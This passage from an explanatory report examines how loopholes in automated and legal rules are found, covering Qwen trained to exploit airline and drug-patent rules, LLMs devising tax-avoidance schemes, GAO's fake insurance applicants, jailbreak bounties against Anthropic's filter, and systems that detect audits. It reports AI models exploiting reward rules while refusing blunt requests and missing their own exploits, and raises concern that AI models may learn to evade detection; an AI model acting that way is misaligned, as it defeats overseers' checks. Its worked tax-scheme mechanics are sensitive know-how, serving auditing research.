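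After training, Qwen recommended such tickets. It advised the traveller to take only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would continue to Denver, and to keep frequent-flyer numbers off the booking. It also suggested comparing fuel surcharges, booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead and using the browser's incognito mode. Gemini matched this one plan to nine of the ten known fixes.

That score looks too high. Comparing ticket prices with surcharges included is ordinary shopping, but the researchers count it as exploiting a gap in how surcharges are audited. A plan that lists many tips can match many fixes without explaining how to exploit any of the loopholes those fixes address. Much of the advice also resembles what travel websites have published for years.

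The drug-patent system is based on the Hatch-Waxman Act, the American law on approving generic medicines. A company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay approval of the generic for 30 months, and the original law let it obtain several delays in a row. Qwen exploited this loophole first. Congress closed it in 2003 by allowing only one delay for each generic application. Qwen then used settlements in which the patent holder pays the competitor to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 can violate competition law. Its later plans exploited gaps that Congress has discussed but not closed, such as moving patients to a slightly altered drug shortly before the old patent expires.

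Liu and colleagues note that the model made its discoveries in the same order as the reforms, then went on to reforms that have not yet been enacted. They caution that this match is only a tendency, since the search follows reward rather than history. The model may already have encountered an unenacted reform, because a bill and the debate about it can appear in its training text long before any vote.

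### Penalties, refusals and self-criticism

Each system deducts points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on the share of known fixes that training recovered.

The design of the experiment may explain part of this result. Rewards depend mainly on a plan's rank, so a heavier penalty matters only if it changes the order of the plans. A plan that never triggers the penalised event also loses nothing, however large the penalty. The same is true of real regulation, where a fine for breaking a rule does not deter anyone who has found a way to comply with it. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether heavier fines would deter people who risk being caught.

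Changes to the training itself also had modest effects. On three of the historical systems, ordinary training recovered 70% of the fixes. The most effective of several changes tested on these systems, making Qwen's output less random, reduced this to 57%, partly by limiting the variety of plans it wrote.

Qwen often refused when it was asked bluntly to hack a system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when it was asked to earn as many points as possible, although the resulting plans exploited the same kinds of gap. When asked to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the exploits. It recognised those with an obvious legal or ethical problem much more reliably than those that relied on a vague procedure or on how two institutions interact. A developer that relies on either the model's refusals or its self-criticism would therefore miss most of the exploits.

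### How much the training added

The researchers compared training against three methods that use the same number of plans but leave the model unchanged. In *repeated sampling*, the model is asked for 60 plans in one go. *Iterative prompting* adds the new patches to the instructions after each round. *Evolutionary search* keeps the highest-scoring plans and has the model combine and alter them. The table gives the share of known fixes that each recovered.

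| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Most of the historical result does not depend on training. If every historical system had ten known fixes, as the airline one did, training recovered 196 of 320 fixes and repeated sampling recovered 172. Training did about as well as evolutionary search on the synthetic systems, and clearly worse than asking 60 times on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that a planted loophole is quick to find, which leaves training little to add. This accounts for a small advantage, but not for the deficit of more than eight percentage points on the fictional systems.

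Another explanation for the historical result is that the model's training data already contained many of the answers. The researchers collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, which language models are commonly trained on. They also asked the model directly about loopholes, but used its answers only to measure how often it refused, so nobody knows how many of the 61.25% it could have reproduced from its training data alone.

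One result does suggest that the model learned something general. When versions of Qwen trained only on the historical systems were tested on the synthetic and fictional ones, the best version beat direct training by more than 15 points on both sets, which would put it above every method in the table. Choosing the best version after seeing the results overstates the gain to expect in practice, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

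Another doubt is that Gemini calculated the scores, wrote the patches and decided which plans matched which fixes. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 of its matching decisions and about 90% of its translations of plans into actions. Qwen correctly guessed which of two plans would score higher only 54% of the time, so it had probably not just learned Gemini's preferences. However, these checks do not establish that a real airline or court would react as the simulation assumes. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

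### Searching tax law

Tax schemes make a better test of reasoning than airline tickets, because public descriptions of the schemes usually leave out the steps. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) worked out the details of 36 known American schemes, most of them from the tax authority's list of abusive transactions. Each scheme took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to work out. The researchers then gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme.

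An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fully work. The researchers take the low success rate as a sign that the models had not memorised much.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund and a *straddle*, a pair of opposite bets of which one gains what the other loses. Suppose that a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and the bets move by $100. The fund sells the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss to deduct. The other investors then put in more money until the taxpayer owns only 10%. When the fund sells the winning bet, the taxpayer's share of the gain is $10. The fund has made nothing overall, but the taxpayer has an $80 loss to set against other income. Because both sales fall in the same tax year, the scheme avoids the American restrictions on straddles. (The other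 investors have an $80 gain, so the group as a whole saves tax only if they pay a lower rate.)

The researchers searched for earlier descriptions of the scheme and found none, though they cannot rule out that a private document in the model's training data described it.

Models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers replaced one step in each known scheme so that the scheme could not work, then asked newer models whether the altered version was at least arguable. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and OpenAI's o3 12, whereas an expert would have accepted none.

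*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) avoided this weakness by translating about a dozen legal provisions into computer code. The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. It tries many ways of setting up subsidiaries and licensing the patent between them, and calculates the profit left after tax.

It rediscovered the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", one of the most profitable arrangements, which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. In the simulation, a subsidiary can pay 90% of its revenue as a licence fee. A German subsidiary that earns $300 million pays $270 million to a Dutch company, leaving $30 million to be taxed in Germany. The Dutch company then passes $243 million to a company set up in Ireland but managed from Bermuda, a tax haven.

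The program also offers a way to look for loopholes that are not already known. All the arrangements it compares do the same business in the same countries, so under a sound tax law they should leave roughly the same profit. When the researchers sorted the arrangements by profit, they found that profit changed in sharp steps. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions far more often than the others. This shows that the method works on a known case, but not that it can find an unknown one, since the researchers chose the provisions with this scheme in mind. Translating laws into code remains the main obstacle, and the language models the researchers tried did not do it reliably enough.

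### Testing a rule before it takes effect

The same searches could help the people who write rules. Two of Blair-Stanek and colleagues' 36 schemes exploited well-publicised flaws in the wording of the 2017 American tax act. A search of the draft might have caught those flaws. Fratrič and colleagues propose testing every new law in public, and Liu and colleagues suggest applying their training method to rules before they take effect.

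The closest thing to a trial of this idea, *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), gave disappointing results. The researchers had lawyers plant serious flaws in existing legislation. In one case, the lawyers narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it was meant to prohibit, though the text still read naturally. The researchers asked six models to review the legislation as if they worked for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, plus or minus 13.5 percentage points.

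A drafter who got a clean report from that model would have learned almost nothing. The models date from mid-2025 and newer ones would probably do better, but a drafting office would need to measure how much better before relying on them. Real flaws can also be very hard for people to see. Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but members only discovered in 2017 how many of them this affected. The deputy prime minister was among those who lost their seats, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

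False alarms are the opposite problem. A quarter of the tax schemes that the two older models proposed would fully work. Suppose a tax office collects 100 such proposals and has o3 discard the hopeless ones. In the tests, o3 accepted 35 of the 36 real schemes and 12 of the 36 broken ones. At those rates it would pass about 24 of the 25 proposals that work and 25 of the 75 that don't. The filter halves the experts' workload, but they still have to check 49 proposals, at rates that often exceed $1,000 an hour. (The calculation is rough, since the researchers had revised both sets of schemes in response to what the models said about them.)

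A search also needs a measure of the rule's purpose that is separate from the score people earn under it. Otherwise it cannot distinguish a loophole from a sensible plan that scores well. SocioHack used past amendments as this measure, but a draft rule has none. The method of comparing tax arrangements that carry out the same business would work for a draft, at least in fields where it is clear which cases deserve equal treatment.

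Anyone who wants to avoid a tax can run the same search, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues have published only five of their 36 schemes, but have shared all of them with researchers at the tax authority. A government that tests a draft before publishing it can find loopholes before others do, but it loses this advantage if it cannot amend the text quickly.

### Patching the wording or the mechanism

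Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the historical systems, with Gemini patching each exploit as before. The best scores came early, but new exploits kept appearing. The airline system accumulated 65 distinct loopholes and 54 patches, and the drug-patent system accumulated 64 loopholes and 58 patches.

Many later plans reworded the same exploit to comply with the latest patch. Liu and colleagues blame the patches, which often banned the visible form of an exploit without removing what made it profitable. The patches had some effect, since most later exploits earned less than the early ones. But they also added dozens of clauses to the rulebook, and honest travellers and drug companies would have to obey them too.

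The hidden-city ticket illustrates the difference. An airline can patch the wording of its rules by forbidding passengers to skip a flight deliberately, but a passenger can still claim to have fallen ill in Chicago. Passengers skip the second flight because the longer journey costs less than the shorter one. If the airline never charged more for part of a route than for the whole route, they would have no reason to do so, and the airline would not need to judge their excuses.

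Drug patents present a similar choice. If the law only limits 30-month delays, each extra month without competition is still just as valuable, so a company still has reason to pay competitors to stay out of the market or to alter the drug slightly. Capping the total period of protection across all versions of a drug would make most of these tactics pointless.

Liu and colleagues recommend patches aimed at the mechanism, but their experiments did not directly compare the two kinds of patch. The case for mechanism patches therefore rests on the failures of the other kind and on the reasoning above. Mechanism patches also have greater drawbacks. An airline might remove the price difference by raising the cheap fare to Denver, and a cap on protection could discourage companies from improving a drug in ways patients would want.

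A mechanism patch can also prohibit legitimate arrangements. Fratrič and colleagues had a program learn a general description of the avoidance schemes from their structure, such as which country each company is managed from and which company licenses the patent to which, without reference to particular tax provisions. Of the arrangements that fitted the description, 83% were avoidance schemes by the researchers' definition. A ban based on it would have prohibited about one legitimate arrangement for every five schemes it stopped.

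## How loopholes are found

People who look for faults in a decision rule that is in use usually cannot read the rule, as the model in SocioHack could, and what they find depends on their access to it. Anyone eligible can apply and see the result. A customer of the company that sells the rule can submit the same file repeatedly. The deployer can watch every decision and also controls much of what an auditor can see.

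### Invented applicants for health insurance

In a *covert test*, a tester submits invented cases to a live system to see what it decides. The tester needs no more access than an ordinary applicant has and knows the correct decision in advance, because a fictitious applicant should never qualify.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, has run such tests on HealthCare.gov, the website where people in most states buy private health insurance. CMS, the Medicare agency, also runs this marketplace. For people who qualify, the government pays part of the premium directly to the insurer. In 2024, it spent nearly $124 billion on these subsidies for about 19.5 million people.

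*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, describes four applications for health insurance that investigators made in October 2024 for invented people. They submitted two through the website and two through insurance brokers whom they telephoned. Several checks should have stopped the applications, but all four invented people received fully subsidised insurance for November and December, at a combined cost of about $2,350 a month.

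- *Identity.* The two website applicants failed the online identity check, then got past it with forged documents. Nobody asked the brokers' applicants to prove who they were.
- *Social Security numbers.* The brokers' software flagged both of their applicants' numbers, which the government had never issued. Each broker phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the application through anyway.
- *Income and citizenship.* The marketplace asked three of the four for documents, but the deadlines fell after the end of the year, when the insurance would already have run out. It also told one applicant that it had confirmed their income from documents that GAO had never sent.

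The late deadline is a loophole in the strict sense, because the marketplace followed its own timetable and people who applied in October could collect two months of subsidy before they had to prove anything. Confirming documents that nobody had sent looks more like a malfunction.

For 2025, GAO used 20 invented applicants, including the same four. The marketplace approved 19, and the investigators abandoned the other application when the broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one applicant's coverage for lack of proof of citizenship. The other 18 were still insured in September, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

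Bagdoyan warns that the results are illustrative and cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's 2026 press release, *New Non-Partisan Watchdog Report Finds How Biden-Harris Administration Neglected Program Integrity*, omits that warning and gives the results as 100% and 90% of fake applicants. Both percentages are correct, but they cover only applicants GAO invented. If the marketplace approved every fake application, GAO would get the same result whether one in 1,000 actual applications were fake or one in ten. Four approvals are also a small sample, since a marketplace that caught half of all fake applications would still approve four in a row about 6% of the time.

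The figures are preliminary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Obamacare enrollment fraud?*, GAO expected to finish its final report in the spring or summer of 2026. GAO's July 2026 report is about brokers, and CMS had not yet decided on any new controls for the 2027 enrolment season.

To gauge the scale, GAO also searched the enrolment records, which outsiders cannot do. Over 29,000 Social Security numbers had each been used for more than a year's worth of subsidised insurance within 2023. One was used for more than 125 policies, which added up to 71 years of insurance. CMS officials said they allow repeated use of a number so that its real owner can still enrol after identity theft or a typing error. This also helps people who use stolen numbers. Like the bunching in Colombia, the repeated numbers are evidence of a problem but don't identify who caused it.

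Acting on such signals is also risky. In autumn 2026 the government announced it had removed 760,000 people from the marketplace, citing fraud and improper enrolment. KFF Health News' *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* reports that CMS has since reinstated a small number of people who should have kept their insurance. Some policy experts suspect that others lost coverage because they missed a letter or a phone call. The Robodebt scheme similarly counted a failure to respond as evidence against a person.

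### The same CV, ten times

A tester with an employer's account can submit as many applications as they like and see the scores. For *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International tested two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, this way in January and February 2026. It created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten invented candidates with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each advertisement. Then it sent all ten to a single advertisement, and repeated the procedure for a legal officer job.

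Both products gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate got an interview or a rejection. Comparing scores for identical CVs is a convenient test because the scores should match however good the candidate is, so the tester does not have to judge the candidate.

An unstable score is also a loophole for anyone who can apply more than once. If a CV has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, three attempts give it a 66% chance of passing at least once. The applicant doesn't have to improve the CV or even understand the rule.

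Instability makes other faults harder to detect. In a *paired test*, the tester compares the scores of two applications that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name. Suppose the scores for identical applications have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two copies will then differ by at least 10 points about half the time, so a single pair with different names proves little. Even with ten copies of each version, a gap of less than about 9 points between the averages could easily be chance. A tester should therefore measure how much the scores of identical applications vary before interpreting a gap between different ones.

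Privacy International also submitted a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement. It scored higher than the human-written one, although it left out the names of the candidate's employers and university, an omission a recruiter would probably notice at once.

This result may reflect word matching rather than a preference for machine writing, because the ChatGPT version borrowed the advertisement's language. A product that looks for matching words would reward a person who did the same. Xu, Li and Jiang's controlled comparison is better evidence of a preference for machine writing. Privacy International could separate the two explanations by adding a CV that a person had written in the advertisement's language. Its tests cover only two jobs, and Manatal describes its AI features as a trial version that may change.

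### A residency product rebuilt from patents

Chad Markey could not run tests like these. He was about to graduate from an American medical school and had applied to 82 residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train. He had good grades, at least ten published papers and strong references, but the programmes kept rejecting him. He suspected that the cause was Cortex, a Thalamus product that displays applicants' files to the hospitals. About 1,500 residency programmes use it, according to Futurism's summary of a *WIRED* investigation.

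Markey had taken three leaves of absence because of a severe autoimmune disease. His record listed them as voluntary and for "personal reasons". To test whether that wording had hurt him, he studied the company's patents and used two AI coding assistants to write a program based on them. He then ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. Mondaq reports that the program scored applicants much higher when they described a leave in accurate medical terms than when they gave "personal reasons".

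Thalamus denies using an algorithm to score or rank that year's applicants. On its website, it promises "no automatic filtering, selection or rejection". According to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the main application service, the Cortex tool extracts grades from transcripts, puts them on a common scale, and reads personal statements for signs of interest in an academic career.

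Markey's program cannot show whether the wording of a leave affects Cortex's results. A company may never build what its patent describes, or may change it before anyone uses it. Patents also leave out details such as the exact weights, so Markey and his coding assistants had to supply them. Many programs would fit the same patents, and in some of them the wording of a leave would have no effect. Running 60,000 invented applicants instead of 6,000 would have measured the behavior of Markey's program more precisely, but it would not have made the program more like Cortex.

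Other facts in the case are just as inconclusive. Only five of the 82 programmes told *WIRED* that they did not use Cortex. If programmes without it invited one in ten applicants like Markey, he would still have had a 59% chance of getting no invitation from any of the five, so their responses to him could hardly show whether Cortex made a difference. Markey received ten offers after emailing programme administrators directly, which Futurism calls a smoking gun. But a tired human reader could also have overlooked him, and a personal email may help any applicant. None of this establishes the Mondaq article's further claim that Cortex rejected him.

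The company's denial has limits too, because a tool that ranks nobody can still influence a reader through the grades it displays, and Cortex has displayed wrong ones. Doctors at a national meeting noticed grades changing on the screen, which the chief executive attributed to users clicking too fast. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* says the company compared about 20,000 grades with the original documents and raised accuracy above 99.3%. If 0.7% of grades were wrong and the errors were independent, almost 5% of applicants with seven grades would have at least one mistake. The evidence for wrong grades is stronger than anything in the reconstruction, because people saw them in the real product and could check them against a transcript.

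A reconstruction is still useful for deciding what to ask. Markey's result suggests giving the real Cortex two files that differ only in how they describe a leave of absence, a test Thalamus or a hospital could run in an afternoon. Markey also requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. Such a request is free and concerns the actual system.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

A deployer can test the real rule on real cases, but even careful tests may not predict what happens once the rule is in use. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications needed a closer look, a choice its staff had always made. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the European newsroom Lighthouse Reports,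 traces what happened.

Smart Check combined 15 facts about each application into a risk score and sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. The 15 facts did not include gender or ethnic background, though some might be correlated with them.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. The experts' findings did not affect the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

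To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications, now with real consequences. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It mostly led to more investigations, which were about as likely to be justified as those under the old process. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

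Part of the problem was that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of the general caseload. A hypothetical model might flag 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of all applications deserved investigation, 70% of its flags would be correct, but if only 7% did, just 15% would be. The city could have reduced the number of wrong flags by raising the threshold for flagging.

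The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause. Three months of applications in one city is a fairly small sample, so chance may account for some of the bias. The pilot also made the bias harder to judge because the model replaced the staff's screening entirely. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to staff, it could have compared the two methods over the same months and on similar applicants.

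Whether such a test finds bias at all depends on the measure. The table gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not deserve it | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

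Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. About 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others did not deserve investigation (the second row divided by the third). When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot make all the measures equal at once. The difference may come from biased judgements by the staff who labelled the old cases, and none of the four measures would reveal that.

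The Smart Check pilot exposed faults that earlier tests had missed, but the people it wrongly flagged suffered the consequences. They also could not have learned much beforehand. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the city's bias analysis among the pilot's advantages.

### Complaints, incident databases and bounties

The people affected by a rule sometimes find a fault before testers do. Between January and August 2024, CMS received about 275,000 complaints from people who said that someone had enrolled them in marketplace insurance or changed their plan without their consent. Brokers earn commission on each enrolment, so they had a motive to do this.

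GAO then found that at least three brokers had made changes for the same starting date on at least 160,000 of the relevant applications for 2024, or 1.5%. In July 2024 CMS began requiring new brokers to join a call with the customer and CMS's call centre before taking over an enrolment. CMS later said that plan changes involving brokers had fallen by nearly 70%. But a broker may be able to avoid the call by submitting a new application. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce counts 66,548 confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrolments and plan switches in 2023 and more than 300,000 in 2025.

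Complaints are slow, since many people may not have learned of a switch until they received a tax notice or a doctor turned them away. They are also one-sided, because people who benefit from a loophole, such as a family with an undeserved poverty score or a borrower whose loan depended on a stranger's credit card, have no reason to report it.

Incident databases collect such stories. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, which holds press coverage such as the NBC article about ICE's recruits and The Atlantic's *The Job Market Is Hell* (2025). A fault is usually recorded there only after a journalist or a victim has noticed it. Deployers can search the database to learn how similar products have failed. But the number of entries is a poor guide to how common a fault is, because newspapers cover dramatic failures and most people who receive a wrong score never find out.

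A *bug bounty*, a long-established practice in computer security, pays outsiders for faults they find. Twitter applied the practice to bias in 2021. Users had posted pairs of faces to show that its software for cropping photographs seemed to favour white people, and Twitter's own tests had found that it modestly favoured white people and women. The company published the code and offered prizes of up to $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and gradually altered them until the software rated them as more worth showing. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry found that the software tended to crop out people with white or grey hair. Twitter's published tests had covered race and gender, so the contest extended the search to faults the company had not measured.

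A bounty in which nobody finds a loophole is less informative than one in which somebody does. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a filter meant to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a method that defeated the filter on every test question. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a revised version that refused far fewer harmless questions. Within a week, four of 339 participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. Because the filter had changed, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the larger number of attackers.

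Most deployers offer no such reward, and a tester who creates false accounts may break a product's terms of use. In 2025 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a central body to pass each report to every company it may concern. The central body matters most for products that many deployers share. PromptArmor's report about the legal assistant Vincent shows that a private warning can lead to a repair, but there is little evidence yet on how well a general reporting system would work for decision rules.

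### How many tests a rare fault takes

Suppose that a rule fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* random tests all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

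Ten thousand tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. A lender that decides 20 million cases a year could still be making 6,000 of the mistakes it tested for. To rule out a fault that affects 1 case in 50,000, it would need about 150,000 tests without a failure, and someone would have to know the right decision in each. If checking a file takes ten minutes, that is 25,000 hours of work.

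A directed search can do much better. Suppose the earlier rule with thirty yes-or-no inputs goes wrong whenever three particular inputs are all "yes". If each is "yes" for one applicant in 37, independently of the others, all three are "yes" for about 1 applicant in 50,000. But a tester who can invent applicants can set each input by tossing a coin, so that all three are "yes" in one test out of eight on average. A hundred such applicants have about a 95% chance of covering all 32,480 possible settings of three inputs, counting every group of three.

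However, many of the invented applicants will be impossible people, such as a pensioner aged 19, and a strange decision about them may not matter. The method also works less well for faults that depend on more inputs. A fault that depends on ten inputs appears in only one in 1,024 applicants generated by coin toss, so a tester needs about 3,000 applicants to have a 95% chance of triggering it. The tester still has to recognise a wrong decision on sight. GAO and Privacy International chose cases that made this easy, using people who did not exist and identical CVs.

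The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, which stops being true once applicants learn of a fault and exploit it.

### When the audited party can recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the rule treats a test like any other case. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated that assumption until 2015. Their software detected official emissions tests, using signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. More official tests would only have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

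METR's concern that AI models may learn to avoid detection raises the same difficulty without a dishonest manufacturer.

A deployer may recognise even covert tests. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that the taxi company Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers working illegally. Greyball used clues such as accounts opened near government offices and credit cards linked to the police. The officials' phones then displayed cars that did not exist. An agency's tests are similarly easy to spot if it always uses the same kind of invented person, such as one with an impossible Social Security number.

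Tools that explain a model's decisions have the same weakness. Some of them make many slightly altered copies of a real case and record how the decision changes, but the copies often look unlike any real person. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a rule that used race to decide cases that looked real and switched to a harmless feature for cases that looked altered. The tools often listed the harmless feature as the most important.

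A deployer that supplies the evidence for an audit can falsify it without having to detect a test. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports the records of individual applicants, so the city ran the journalists' analyses itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports admits that the city could have invented the numbers. It saw no sign of this, and the numbers matched internal documents that were unflattering to the city. But even when a deployer is honest, poor records can leave an auditor almost as uncertain as dishonesty would. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data.

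Even where a law requires an audit, the deployer may choose what to hand over. If a lender made 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and quietly removed half of the wrong ones from the file, the auditor would find 50 errors in 950 decisions and report an error rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. Checking the remaining records more carefully would not help, because they are all genuine.

The auditor could discover the omission by picking applicants at random from a list that the lender did not compile and checking whether each one is in the file. If 5% of the records are missing, a sample of 60 applicants has about a 95% chance of including at least one who is not in the file. This is the rule of three again, since 3/60 is 5%. The hard part is getting the list, which might have to come from a credit bureau, a trade union or the applicants themselves.

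## Whether to keep a rule secret

Deployers that keep a rule secret from auditors and the public often say that disclosing it would invite gaming. The cases in Colombia and Kenya give this claim some support. Colombian officials began pushing families below the poverty threshold after the government explained the formula to them, and the standard rule in Nairobi made larger errors once participants could see it.

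### The case for secrecy

The IRS, the American tax authority, scores tax returns to choose which to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg criticise such secrecy but report the usual defence of it. If people knew which returns the IRS looks for, anyone whose return didn't fit could cheat with little risk. On this argument, secrecy deters even taxpayers whom the IRS would never have audited.

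Automation strengthens the argument, because a fixed rule cannot grow suspicious of a popular trick as a judge or a loan officer can.

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky define gaming much as economists do and distinguish four kinds.

- *Avoidance* means staying out of the rule's reach, like a drunk driver who knows where the police checkpoints are.
- *Altered conduct* means changing the behaviour that the rule looks at. A drug smuggler who knows that last-minute cash tickets look suspicious might book two weeks ahead with a credit card.
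- *Obfuscation* means swamping the rule with false alarms, for example by sending out many innocent travellers who fit the smuggler's profile.
- *Altered input* means supplying false data, such as an invented degree.

Bambauer and Zarsky also warn against exaggerating the damage from gaming. They ask whether gaming would make a good rule worse than the other available ways of deciding (quoted in Cofone and Strandburg, 2026, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*). By that test, a lender could publish its rule even if gaming made the rule less accurate, as long as it still did better than the lender's loan officers.

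### Four conditions for harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure can seriously increase the threat of harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold.

1. The proxy is weak, meaning that it is only loosely tied to what the deployer wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that decision subjects can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost, including the cost of changing several inputs together if the rule requires that.
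4. The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

The table applies the conditions to two inputs.

| Condition | Years of repaid loans | Wording of a CV |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proxy | No, if the loans were the applicant's own | Yes, since anyone can use the right words |
| Changeable | Yes, but only over years | Yes, in minutes |
| Worth the cost | Rarely, for someone who struggles to repay | Almost always |
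| Undeserved gain | Usually not, since repaying on time is the habit the lender wants | Usually, since the applicant's skills stay the same |

A lender can therefore safely announce that it counts years of repaid loans, while an employer that published a list of the words it rewards would soon receive CVs full of them. But whether the lender's rule is safe to publish depends on how its records work. Where people can pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account, they can buy a long credit history instead of building one over years. That history reveals little about the buyer, so all four conditions hold.

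Some applicants who reword a CV deserve the job, and the rule would otherwise have missed them. Cofone and Strandburg count such changes as correcting an error, and give the example of applicants who change their names on an application because the rule has learned a racial bias from past decisions.

They expect harmful gaming to be uncommon. People cannot change some inputs, such as their height, and gaming a rule that combines many inputs in complicated ways may require several coordinated changes. They also consider false data a minor threat, because deployers can rely on third-party records, which few applicants could hack.

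This underrates organised gaming. In Colombia the people who recorded the answers could falsify them, and GAO's investigators used forged documents to get invented applicants past an identity check. A business can also work out the necessary changes once and sell them to thousands of people, so the cost to each applicant may be much lower than the complexity of the rule suggests. Secrecy offers little protection against prompt injection, because an applicant can order a language model to rank them first without knowing anything about the employer's prompt.

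### What a deployer may want to hide

In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg look at the deployer's own motives. They treat deployers as agents of the public, entrusted with decisions that outsiders cannot easily check. They count private lenders and employers as such agents because laws, such as those against discrimination, give these firms duties to the public. They acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties should go.

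An agent whose work is hard to check may choose a proxy that takes little effort, or correct only the errors that others would notice. For example, a court will face criticism if someone it releases commits a crime, but people may not notice if it detains someone unnecessarily. If the court's prediction tool favours detention for this reason, keeping the rule secret lets the court avoid explaining why.

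A deployer's warning about gaming can be true and self-serving at once. Weak proxies are the easiest to game, and they are also what a careless deployer would most like to hide. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want deployers to consider a stronger proxy before resorting to secrecy. In one of their examples, a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. If it asks for ten hours of volunteering, many applicants will do the ten hours just to get the job. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, or about 2,600 hours, hardly anyone will do so for that reason alone, and the charity can publish the requirement. (It would also lose devoted applicants who had to spend those hours earning a living.)

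Deployers also claim that their rules are trade secrets. Secrecy can encourage firms to invest in better rules by keeping competitors from copying them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this reason doesn't apply when a government agency writes its own rule, and is weak when the agency has already paid a company under contract to develop one.

### Error profiles

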